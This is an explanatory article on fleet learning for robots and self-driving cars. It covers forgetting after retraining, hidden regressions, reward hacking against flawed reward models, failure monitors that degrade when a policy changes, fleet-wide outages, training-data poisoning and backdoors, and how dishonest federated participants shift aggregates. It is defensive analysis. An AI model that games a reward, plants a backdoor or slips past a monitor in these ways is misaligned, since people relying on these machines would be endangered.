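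Zhu and colleagues also tried the system on a small autonomous shuttle, using about 14,000 images, or some 16 minutes of video. The small model's error fell with each round of retraining. But the large model had labelled the shuttle's images, so the falling error shows that the two models increasingly agreed, not that the small model became more accurate. The large model scored only 45% for people in the Waymo test, and the small model can learn to repeat its misses.

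So far, the method has taught one vehicle at a time, and pooling video from several is future work. The shuttle's computer can run the old and new detectors together, which adds less than a millisecond per image. Zhu and colleagues use this for a smooth changeover, but it would also suit a release gate well, because a vehicle could compare the two detectors on live traffic before relying on the new one.

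### Averaging weights instead of pooling recordings

Uploading video is expensive, and the owner of a drone or a factory may not want to share it. Federated learning leaves the recordings where they are, and a coordinator merges the units' retrained weights by taking a weighted average:

w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Here w_k stands for the weights from unit k, n_k is the number of examples that unit trained on, and n is the total across all units. Suppose three drones that inspect power lines have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images, and after training, one weight is 0.2 on the first, 0.3 on the second and 0.9 on the third. The merged value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.3. The coordinator does the same for every other weight, sends out the merged model and starts another round.

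Weighting by the number of examples has a good reason behind it. If every unit takes one small training step from the same starting weights, then

w_k = w_0 − η g_k

where w_0 is the starting weights, η is the step size and g_k is the direction in which that unit's average error rises fastest. The weighted average is then w_0 − η Σ (n_k / n) g_k. A central trainer with all the recordings in one place would have taken exactly the same step. In practice, units often take many steps between rounds to save on communication, and the match is no longer exact.

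The difference matters most when units have learned different things. For example, a model might have a single weight that decides which side of a pylon a drone passes, with −1 for left and +1 for right. If two drones with equal amounts of data learn −1 and +1, each flies safely, but the average is 0, which steers a drone straight at the pylon. Real models have millions of weights or more and seldom fail so simply, but good local models still do not guarantee a good merged one. Averaging also weights each drone by how many examples it has, regardless of how rare they are. If one drone in a hundred has flown in icing conditions and all have equal data, its weights make up 1% of the average.

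Each unit has to get its learning signal from its own surroundings. A drone can check its forecast of battery use against the flight's actual consumption, but it cannot as easily find out that it mistook a cracked insulator for a sound one unless an inspector enters the right answer. The averaging rule does not include a test of the merged model before release. A coordinator can add one, but without the recordings it may struggle to trace a strange result to its cause or to spot a unit that has deliberately sent harmful weights.

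### Moving a skill to a different body

The methods described so far all assume that the receiving machine can use the same weights. A policy that outputs positions for seven joints is of little use to an arm with six, and even a difference in camera height can cause a policy to make errors. Lirui Wang's 2025 MIT doctoral thesis, *Robot Fleet Learning From Heterogeneous Data*, treats such differences as the central problem of fleet learning and explores ways to align what different machines sense and to merge their policies.

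A method called Kinematic Intelligence avoids merging. *How to teach the same skill to different robots*, a 2026 account from EPFL, the Swiss technical university where researchers developed the method, describes how it works. A person first demonstrates a task while motion-capture equipment records the movement. Software converts the recording into a general movement strategy that isn't specific to any robot. The software then fits the strategy to each robot's body, using the researchers' classification of the physical limits of different designs, such as how far each joint can turn and which positions an arm must avoid to remain stable.

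In the test, a person pushed a wooden block off a conveyor belt onto a workbench, placed it on a table and threw it into a basket. Three different commercial robots then repeated the sequence together, each doing different steps, and still succeeded when the researchers reassigned the steps. The robots learned from a human demonstration, so this is only a borderline case of machine-to-machine learning. But the same conversion could in principle start from a robot's movements, and a factory that replaced one brand of arm with another would not have to teach every task again.

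Kinematic Intelligence also applies a constraint to every transferred skill before a robot performs it, which the AgiBot training loops do not. EPFL calls the resulting movements safe, which is a fair description of the robot's own mechanics. But a throw can stay within every joint limit and still hit someone who has walked in front of the basket. EPFL describes no step at which a person checks whether a skill suits the new robot's surroundings.

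### The routes compared

Of these routes, only separate releases by a manufacturer are in routine service. They also most easily leave time for human review, though a route could be in routine service without documented review, or the reverse. The last column covers only review before release.

| Route | Source of the learning signal | Maturity | Documented human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central retraining with separate releases, as for cars | People or software label fleet records | Routine service | Possible for each version; depends on the manufacturer and the law |
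| Live central retraining, *SOP* | Mainly human corrections | Research, 10 robots | None described for versions sent during training |
| Live central retraining, Wang and colleagues | Success or failure, with some human corrections | Research, 16 robots | None described for versions sent during training |
| Large model labels for a small one, Zhu and colleagues | The large model | Research, one small shuttle | None described |
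| Federated averaging | Each unit's own data and labels | Mostly research in vehicles and robots | None in the rule itself; a coordinator can add it |
| Skill transfer between bodies, EPFL | A human demonstration | Research, three robots | None described; software enforces each robot's physical limits |

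## What can go wrong when a machine is retrained after its safety tests?

A safety test applies only to the weights that engineers tested. Retraining replaces them, and the new weights can fail tests that the old ones passed, even when nobody has tampered with the data. Researchers have measured failures caused by forgetting and by wrong machine-made labels on physical robot arms. They have also found, in recordings from physical arms, that a safety monitor can stop working when the policy changes. Evidence on rewards that favour speed over safety comes mostly from simulation. Direct tests of a policy retrained at one site and then run at another are hard to find.

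### Forgetting

A model keeps all its skills in the same weights, so training on a new skill can damage an old one. A small training step on new data changes the average error on old data by roughly

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

Here η is the step size. The gradients g_old and g_new have one number per weight and give the directions in which error on the old and new data, respectively, rises fastest. Training moves the weights against g_new. If the two gradients point broadly the same way, their dot product is positive and the old skill improves too. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the dot product is negative and error on the old data rises.

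Suppose a model has two weights, with error gradients g_new = (2, 1) on the new data and g_old = (−1, 1) on the old data, and a learning rate of η = 0.1. One training step on the new data lowers the error on that data by about 0.1 × (2×2 + 1×1) = 0.5. The dot product of the two gradients is −2 + 1 = −1, so the same step raises the error on the old data by about 0.1. An engineer who checks only the new data would see the improvement but miss this increase.

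Replay mixes old recordings into the training. If half the examples are old, the step follows the average of the two gradients, (0.5, 1), which lowers the new error by 0.2 and the old one by 0.05. A constrained update instead removes the part of g_new that conflicts with g_old, leaving (1.5, 1.5). This step lowers the new error by 0.45 and doesn't change the old one. Real training takes thousands of steps and the gradients change along the way, so neither method guarantees that the new error will fall or that the old one won't rise.

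In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on two physical arms. They took π0.5, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and taught it five one-arm tasks in sequence. They did the same with five two-arm tasks. The scores below are averages out of 100, with partial credit for completed steps.

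| Training method | One-arm tasks | Two-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| One model, all tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One model, one task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One model, one task after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

After learning its fifth one-arm task, the model trained without replay scored 0 at hanging a cup on a rack, the second task it had learned. Replay, which mixes stored recordings of earlier tasks into the new training, prevented this when about one training batch in five came from those recordings. It used at most 100 recordings, compared with 500 demonstrations for each task. When only one batch in twenty came from the recordings, scores on earlier tasks still fell by 21 points on average.

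Two-arm skills were more fragile than one-arm skills. When one-arm and two-arm tasks alternated, training on a one-arm task suppressed the movements of the idle arm. A robot that had learned to hold a pot with one arm and drop bread into it with the other could lose that skill by practising one-arm tasks. The usual amount of replay was not enough, so the researchers raised it to 30% of batches and drew two-arm recordings twice as often. This cut the average loss on earlier tasks to 2.7 points.

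The resistance to forgetting reported in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) depends on replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training. In one set of simulated tasks, a large pretrained model's success rate on earlier tasks fell by about 70 percentage points without replay and essentially not at all with it. When the update penalised changes to important weights, the loss was still 61 points. Retraining restored forgotten skills in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, but it used all the original demonstrations for the task, so a company could do the same only if it had noticed the loss and kept the recordings.

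Forgetting also affects driving models, at least in simulation. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two planners, models that choose a car's path from the positions of nearby road users. They trained the planners on recordings of real traffic, sorted into seven groups by type of scene, one group after another. In the main run, a group labelled "stationary" came last, and training on it raised one planner's average path error on the other six groups by 8.22 metres. Replay removed 98.8% of that increase and a constrained update removed 97.1%. When the stationary group came first, the planner collapsed before either protection was active. The researchers also left out the common step of averaging weights over time, and this may have made the collapse worse.

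In that case, freezing most of the model and training only small added modules caused about twice as much damage to the other groups as retraining every weight. Replay does not always work so well. *H2C* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied a form of it to models that predict how traffic will move, and reduced forgetting by an average of 22.71%.

### Regressions that an average conceals

Suppose an update raises a warehouse robot's average success rate from 95% to 97%. In one run in 1,000, a person reaches into the robot's path, and the update lowers the robot's chance of stopping in time from 99% to 80%. This lowers the overall average by 0.001 × (0.99 − 0.80) = 0.00019, or about 0.02 percentage points. The gain in ordinary runs is about a hundred times larger, so the drop can't be seen in the average.

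After retraining, total failures per million runs drop from 50,000 to 30,000, but failures to stop for a person rise from 10 to 200. If the other failures are dropped parcels, the company breaks fewer goods, but its machines endanger people twenty times as often.

Running more ordinary tests is a slow way to find that the new version handles the hazard worse than the old one. A test of 120 typical runs has about an 11% chance of including the hazard at least once. Even after 10,000 runs, there is about a 14% chance that the new version has never failed at the hazard. Staging the hazard 50 times works far better, because the new version would fail about ten times and the old one probably once or never.

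Comparing the same cases before and after an update can also show changes that the overall pass rate misses. Li and colleagues counted a simulated drive as a pass if the car finished without an at-fault collision, stayed on the road in the right direction and made reasonable progress. Updates to one of their planners changed the result in 26% to 29% of scenarios outside the group being learned, while the net pass rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Some of this is chance, since two training runs that differed only in their random seed gave different results in 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. But a car that no longer yields at a crossing where it used to is dangerous even if the change is due to chance.

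The choice of measure can also hide a regression. All 12 updated versions of that planner scored lower than the deployed model in closed-loop simulation, where the car's own actions affect what happens next. But six of them predicted paths that matched the recordings better than the deployed model's did, so a release test based on path error would have approved them.

No update in the main experiment measurably beat the deployed model in closed-loop tests. The 56 test scenarios were too few to detect modest gains, but on a larger set of 630, every final version the researchers tested scored below the model it would have replaced. The researchers built the sequence of updates from old recordings and trained one of the two "deployed" models themselves, so these results do not show that carmakers' updates usually make cars worse.

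A regression can also appear and disappear between tests. When the stationary group came fourth of seven in the training order, the planner with neither replay nor a constrained update collapsed, and the next round of training largely repaired it. A company that tested only the final version would have missed the collapse. If its fleet received every version, as in the AgiBot experiments, the machines would have run the collapsed planner before it was repaired.

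### Experience from one site

A policy that learns to work well in one place can be wrong in another. For example, a delivery robot might learn that it can keep moving because trained warehouse staff step aside. In a hospital corridor, a patient with a walking frame may not get out of the way.

Replay does not solve this if the two places look alike to the robot's sensors, because the recordings show different actions in what appears to be the same situation. If 90% of the recordings come from the warehouse, a policy that imitates them will keep moving about 90% of the time in both places. The policy needs some indication of where the robot is, or the hospital needs its own version.

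The nearest experiment is again Li and colleagues' work, although their groups are types of scene rather than sites. When they cut every group to 10,000 examples, the stationary group still added 3.94 metres of error to the others, far more than any other group did. So the content of narrow data matters as well as the amount.

Pooling the groups before training recovered much of the loss. The planner that had collapsed reached a final driving score of 0.822 with pooled data and 0.318 without, on a scale where 1 is best. The deployed model scored 0.823, so pooling prevented nearly all of the drop but did not improve the planner.

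On physical robots, the evidence is indirect. *Learning from Fleet Experience* sometimes found lower success after training on a single robot's corrections. Zhu, Hong and colleagues found a problem with how software rescales recorded movements to a standard range before training. If each site uses its own scale, the same output could mean a reach of 5 centimetres at one site and 10 at another. Their robot arms learned best when the scale from the first task stayed fixed. That is an easy precaution, provided the first task covers the range of movements that later tasks need.

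### Labels made by machines

When people or models label training data, random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but a policy can learn to exploit consistent ones. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a model that judges from camera images whether a robot has done what it was told. In simulation, the policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the drawers, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change that could be due to chance.

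Robometer did not prefer the wrong drawer. It gave those attempts scores close to those of successes, and well above attempts in which the robot achieved nothing. The effect follows from a standard formula for training that keeps a new policy close to the old one:

p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Here p is the probability of an outcome x, r is its score, and a larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% achieve nothing, with scores of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.10. With β at 0.5, successful attempts rise to 34% and those that achieve nothing fall to 41%, but attempts that open the wrong drawer also rise, to 25%, even though success has the highest score.

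Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Source of the training reward | Requested drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the drawers | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with edited images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The 14-point gap between Robometer and the simulator's record has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

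A routine check of Robometer would not have caught this. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The many easy failures hid the difficult ones in the overall figure, just as ordinary runs hide a rare hazard.

The researchers fix this with the edited images in the last row. Software edits each image to return every object that the instruction does not mention to its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer earns a high score. An independent label also works. In a factory, a switch on each drawer could record which one opened, and it would not share the camera model's mistakes.

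Rephrasing the task can also change how models of this kind score the same robot run, according to *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026).

When a flawed model scores a robot's possible actions, giving it more actions to choose from can make the robot less safe. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot policy proposes several actions and a second model, the verifier, picks the one it scores highest. With a flawed verifier, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 reduced safe completion from 82% to 70% in a group of tasks about human safety, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers highlighted this group because the effect was strong there. With a perfect verifier, more candidates made the robot safer across all 60 cases. The experiment did not change any weights, but retraining also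 favours whatever scores highest.

Errors may also build up over successive rounds if a model's mistakes shape the data that trains its replacement. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that errors can persist through updates in this way. *CriticHack* does not test whether this happens, because Robometer stayed fixed throughout.

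### Rewards for speed and completion

Even with perfect labels, a reward can leave out something that matters. In one task in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, a robot places a banana. When there were more candidate actions to choose from, violations rose from 40% of attempts to 80%. The robot still completed the task every time, so a reward based only on completion would have stayed the same.

In driving, the usual conflict is between making progress and avoiding collisions. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) describes a simulated planner that had learned to drive by imitation but was slow. The researchers retrained it on a combined score in which progress had 5/12 of the weight. Progress was the easiest part to improve, so the planner learned to drive more aggressively. It collided and left the drivable area more often, and its combined score fell. The researchers' solution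 is to train for progress first and then for safety, so a version taken partway through training could be the most dangerous.

Adding a penalty for collisions is an obvious fix, but the penalty has to be large enough. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) gives a planner a reward equal to its progress, at most 1, if it avoids a collision and −1 if it does not. Compare a careful planner that makes 0.8 of the possible progress and collides in 1% of drives with a fast one that makes full progress and collides in 5%:

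careful: 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.782

fast: 0.95 × 1.0 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.900

The fast planner scores higher, and would until it collided in about 11% of drives. A collision penalty of 4 would make the two planners roughly equal. A much higher penalty creates a different problem, because a planner can avoid collisions by hardly moving, as *CorrectionPlanner* also mentions.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compared training methods in simulation. One method had a collision rate of 0.817, which the researchers attribute to a reward that puts efficiency ahead of safety, while another made the car almost stop. The researchers' own method cut the collision rate by 77%, to 0.190, and still completed routes. That rate is still far too high for a car on the road.

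For physical robots, this risk is plausible but not yet established. The robots in *Learning while Deploying* finished long tasks sooner, but the published results do not include how close the arms came to people, so they cannot show whether the extra speed made the robots less safe.

### A monitor fitted to the old policy

Some robots have a failure monitor, a small model that reads signals from inside the policy and raises an alarm when an attempt seems likely to fail. Engineers fit the monitor to recordings of one policy, and retraining can change what the signals mean. If the old policy hesitated before it dropped something, the monitor may have learned to detect hesitation, and a new policy that drops things without hesitating would not set off the alarm.

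In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested a failure monitor on 434 recorded runs of four policies on physical robot arms. They measured how often the monitor gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful run of the same task, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.62, already weak, on the task that engineers had fitted the monitor to, and 0.536 after a switch to a different task and a different set of model weights. Adjusting the alarm threshold cannot improve this measure, because the threshold does not change which runs have the higher scores.

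Their remedy is to refit the last layer of the monitor after every attempt, using only whether the attempt succeeded. This raised the score after a switch to 0.656, compared with 0.613 for a monitor refitted from scratch with the exact moment of the switch known. But in the first ten runs after a switch, the updating monitor and the frozen one both scored 0.53. The updating monitor reached 0.71 by runs 21 to 30. A fleet would therefore have the least protection just after an update, when a bad update first does damage. Continual refitting also lowered the score when nothing had changed. Before any switch, the updating monitor scored 0.56 and the frozen one 0.62.

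Each switch changed the task as well as the weights, so the experiment cannot show how much of the decline came from the new policy. There was no decline for one of the four policies. The researchers also tested the monitor on recordings rather than on working robots, and had too few runs to measure false alarms.

A monitor can also fail by raising false alarms. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports that alarm thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes marked most runs on physical robots as failures when the starting conditions changed. The policy stayed the same in these tests, but a retrained policy that moves differently could plausibly have the same effect. Operators who get constant false alarms tend to ignore them or switch the monitor off.

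The simplest precaution is to release the policy and its monitor together, and to test the monitor on runs of the new policy, including failures. This is practical when a company releases a few versions a year. In the AgiBot systems, new weights could reach a robot within a minute, so a monitor that needs 20 attempts to adjust might never finish adjusting before the next update. But each of those updates changed the policy only slightly, and a monitor might cope better with many small changes than with one large one, though Jadhav and colleagues tested only large ones.

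## How far can one faulty or malicious update spread?

A forgotten skill or a badly chosen reward does limited harm in one robot, but when every machine in a fleet runs the same weights, it can cause a common-mode failure, in which many machines fail in the same way. An average failure rate doesn't show whether machines fail separately or together.

If each car in a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stalling on any day, and each stall has its own cause, such as a worn cable, the fleet averages 4,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.4 stalls a day. If the only fault is instead in the software all the cars share, and it has the same daily chance of appearing, the average is still 0.4, but all 4,000 cars stall at once about once in 27 years, with no stalls in between.

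| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average stalls per day | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Days with no stalls | 67% | 99.99% |
| Worst day in 27 years | Usually 4 or 5 stalls | 4,000 stalls, if the fault appears |
| Chance of three years without a stall | Practically zero | 90% |

After three years, a company with the shared fault would therefore probably have had no stalls, while a company with separate faults would have had about 440.

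A constant daily chance is a simplification, because new shared faults tend to arrive with releases. If one release in 1,000 contains a serious fault that testing misses, a company that releases monthly would send out a faulty release about every 83 years, and one that releases hourly would do so about every six weeks. Small changes probably carry less risk than large ones, but each hourly release would have to be 730 times less risky than a monthly one to cancel out the difference.

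The two fleets would affect emergency services very differently. Suppose a city's tow crews can clear eight cars an hour. They would hardly notice 0.4 stalls a day, but clearing 4,000 stalled cars would take them 500 hours, or about three weeks. A fire engine can get round one stalled car by taking the next street, unless another car has stalled there too, so the harm can grow faster than the number of stalled cars. However, when the fault is shared, engineers have only one cause to find, and a single correction may restart the whole fleet.

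### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and the outage caused a backlog of requests that left some cars waiting in the road.

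Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for its whole global fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If each request took one minute, they could answer 70 a minute. If 80 arrived every minute, about 14% more than they could handle, the queue would grow by ten a minute. After an hour, a new request would wait more than eight minutes, leaving cars standing at junctions across the city.

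Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages during the outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* adds that the count covers stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably a count of stops, since one car can stop several times. Waymo also told the state regulator that remote staff helping during a stop does not prove that the car needed help. It is therefore uncertain how many cars were actually stuck, but people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

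The disruption lasted for hours. Waymo was still carrying passengers at 4 p.m. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, and Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive replied that all the locations the mayor had reported were clear, according to messages reproduced in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo has declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars obstructed traffic.

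Stalled cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, GSMinfo's Ukrainian account of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. 911 calls rose by 40% that day, so the cars got in the way when the city had the least capacity to deal with them. According to city officials cited in Wilkins (2026), *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*, one emergency manager spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold.

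Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, while Waymo mentions only the backlog. Both may have happened. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one.

Neither explanation involves a faulty update. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. The cars all followed the same rule and relied on the same limited pool of people to answer their requests. Testing a single car at a junction with its traffic lights out, with someone free to respond, would not have revealed the problem.

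Waymo's remedy, however, was an update. The company said it was giving every car information about regional outages so that it could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the city that it had trained its hotline staff further and begun to sort problems by urgency. The update should shorten the queue, but fewer requests also mean fewer human checks. If the update has made the cars too decisive at some kind of junction, every car will have the same fault.

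Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Missy Cummings want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to an analysis carried by LexisNexis (2025). The requirements would test whether a company can handle a large-scale failure. This is sensible, because tests of individual cars cannot measure how many calls a hotline can handle. Koopman worries about an earthquake, which could put out traffic lights, overload the phone network and send ambulances across the city all at once.

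### Fleet stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026) that at least 100 cars were affected. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours after his car stopped on an elevated ring road. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. Police reported no injuries, though videos appeared to show other vehicles running into stopped robotaxis.

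An automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that either a communication problem or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop". A safe stop is a reasonable response for one car, but a hundred cars stopping at once can block a city's main roads. Police were still investigating on 3 April, according to *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026), and nobody had said publicly whether an update was involved.

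After Baidu's outage in Wuhan, China suspended new permits for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, as Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports. The suspension also applied to Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stopped.

Waymo had several smaller group failures in 2026. After the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic, and some ran out of charge and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Ordinary drivers were stuck too, but a robotaxi that runs out of charge has no driver to push it out of the way.

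On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. No one was hurt. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state barred the company's cars from freeways after this and another incident the next day, and that Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it operates. The three cars ran the same software, so a likely explanation is that they all misread the scene in the same way, though three human drivers might also have followed one another past the cones. Every other car in the fleet might have misread the scene too.

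Later that month, heavy rain left Waymo cars stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco, and the company paused its service. In May it had recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove into floodwater in Texas, and had tightened their weather limits. Those limits could conceivably make a car more likely to stop at the edge of a flood, but neither Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) nor Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that they caused the November stalls. Waymo paused the service before the next storm, which also stopped the whole fleet but kept the cars from blocking the road.

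No public account attributes any of these stoppages to an update, but they show what happens when many cars react alike, which an update can also cause. In San Francisco, the problem was limited to the area of the blackout, because signals still worked in the other two-thirds of the city. Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, and the effects of a bad update sent to all of them would not be limited to one area.

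### Poisoned data

An attacker could also try to cause a common-mode failure on purpose by corrupting the training data, sending false results to a federated system, or taking over the server that distributes updates. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, a review by Ali, Manzoor and colleagues of research from 2012 to 2026, lists unsafe model updates and compromised credentials among the ways a cloud failure can affect a machine's physical behaviour. It also treats the security of AI updates as an open problem.

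Poisoning means corrupting training data or model updates so that the resulting model misbehaves. Poisoned recordings might show a car driving on when it should have stopped, or a failed attempt labeled as a success. Even if the training software works correctly, it can produce a faulty model from this data, and fleet learning then spreads that model to machines the attacker never accessed.

The share of false recordings in the whole dataset says little about the danger. Suppose a carmaker has a million recordings, of which 100 show a child on a scooter entering the road and the car braking. An attacker adds 100 false ones in which the car carries on. These make up only 0.01% of the dataset but half of all its examples of that situation. A policy that imitates the recordings would brake for the child only about half the time, and its average performance would barely change. With a false recordings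 and h honest ones of a given situation, the share that matters is

a / (a + h)

Rare situations have a small h, so the model's behaviour in them is the easiest to corrupt, and they include many of the most dangerous situations in driving. An attacker may also create what security researchers call a backdoor, by tying the bad behaviour to an unusual signal so that the model performs normally in every test that doesn't contain the signal.

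Some methods for making training more efficient could magnify the effect. *SOP*'s formula draws more heavily on new recordings when the model reproduces them badly, as it often would with false ones. A trainer can limit how much data any one machine contributes for each kind of scene. But if only one car in the fleet has encountered a child on a scooter, the limit also discards most of what the other cars could learn from it about such scenes.

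Training data can be poisoned by accident. A camera knocked out of alignment can send thousands of misleading recordings. The trainer receives much the same data as it would from an attacker, so checking where recordings come from and whether independent sensors agree with them is useful even to a company that nobody is trying to attack.

### A dishonest participant and the average

The weighted average used in federated learning doesn't protect against false reports. If nine honest machines report 1 for a model weight and a dishonest one reports 100, the mean is (9 × 1 + 100) / 10 = 10.9. The dishonest machine can also choose the result, for example by reporting 491 to make the mean 50. A larger fleet doesn't solve the problem, because the machine can report a larger number. Weighting by the number of training examples makes the problem worse if each machine reports its own count, because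 a dishonest one can exaggerate it.

The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is still 1. Replacing the mean with a rule like this is called robust aggregation. Another such rule is the trimmed mean, which discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. The table shows the results for ten machines. Honest machines report 1 and dishonest ones report 100, and the trimmed mean discards two reports at each end.

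| Dishonest machines out of ten | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 30.7 | 17.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 34 | 1 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 6 | 60.4 | 67 | 100 |

The trimmed mean fails once dishonest machines outnumber the reports it discards from each end, and the median fails once they make up half of the fleet. Both limits assume that each machine is counted once. An attacker who can register many fake machines can control half of the reports without compromising half of the fleet, so the coordinator also needs a reliable way to verify which machines are real.

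A coordinator can instead cap how far any one report can differ from the current weights. Capping every report at 2 in the first example would give a mean of 1.1. The cap limits the damage in one round, but a participant could still push the weights in the same direction for many rounds.

All these rules work best when honest machines agree, but honest machines in a real fleet often disagree. Suppose seven drones fly in dry air and learn a weight of 1, while three fly in icing conditions and correctly learn 4. The median is 1, so the merged model learns nothing about ice from the three drones. The mean is 1.9, which is at least closer to 4. A coordinator cannot tell from the reports alone whether the three drones are honest and flying in unusual weather or dishonest.

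Dishonest machines are also harder to detect when honest ones disagree. If nine honest machines report the whole numbers from 1 to 9, the median is 5. Three dishonest machines that each report 9 raise it to 6.5, and none of them looks unusual, because an honest machine also reported 9. If all nine honest machines had reported 5, the median would have stayed at 5 despite the same three dishonest reports.

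The general result is simple. If a share ε of the machines is dishonest, and they all report very high values, the median lands at this position among the honest reports, counted from the lowest:

1 / (2(1 − ε))

If 10% of the reports are dishonest, the merged value is at about the 56th percentile of the honest reports instead of the 50th. At 25% it is at the 67th, and at 40% it is at the 83rd. The effect of these shifts depends on how widely the honest reports vary. If they follow a bell curve, the three shifts are about 0.14, 0.43 and 0.97 standard deviations. Even a small shift could add up to a large one if it happens in every round.

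These calculations concern one weight in one round. They do not predict how often a car would crash, because a tiny change in one weight may matter a great deal in combination with others. Taking the median of each weight separately can also produce a model that no machine trained. If three machines learn the weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of each weight is 0, and the merged model loses what all three learned, even though no update was faulty or malicious.

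Grouping similar machines before merging their reports makes false reports easier to spot. Drones that fly in ice, for example, can form their own group, where a false report stands out because the others agree. But it takes fewer machines to dominate a smaller group. Four drones sending false reports are 4% of a fleet of 100 but half of a group of eight. Privacy protections can also make false reports harder to filter out. Some federated systems encrypt the individual reports so that the coordinator sees only their sum, and it cannot calculate a median from that.

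### What a signed update proves

An attacker who controls the update server can send the same harmful file to every machine. UN cybersecurity rules require carmakers to manage this kind of threat, and the usual technical defence is a digital signature. The manufacturer's software computes a short fingerprint of the update file and signs it with a secret key. Each car holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. If anyone changes even one of the model's weights after signing, the fingerprint no longer matches and the car rejects the file.

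A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. It protects cars against a server that an attacker has taken over, provided the key is kept somewhere else. Because the signature does not prove that the file is recent, an attacker could resend an old signed version with a known fault, so cars also need to check the version number.

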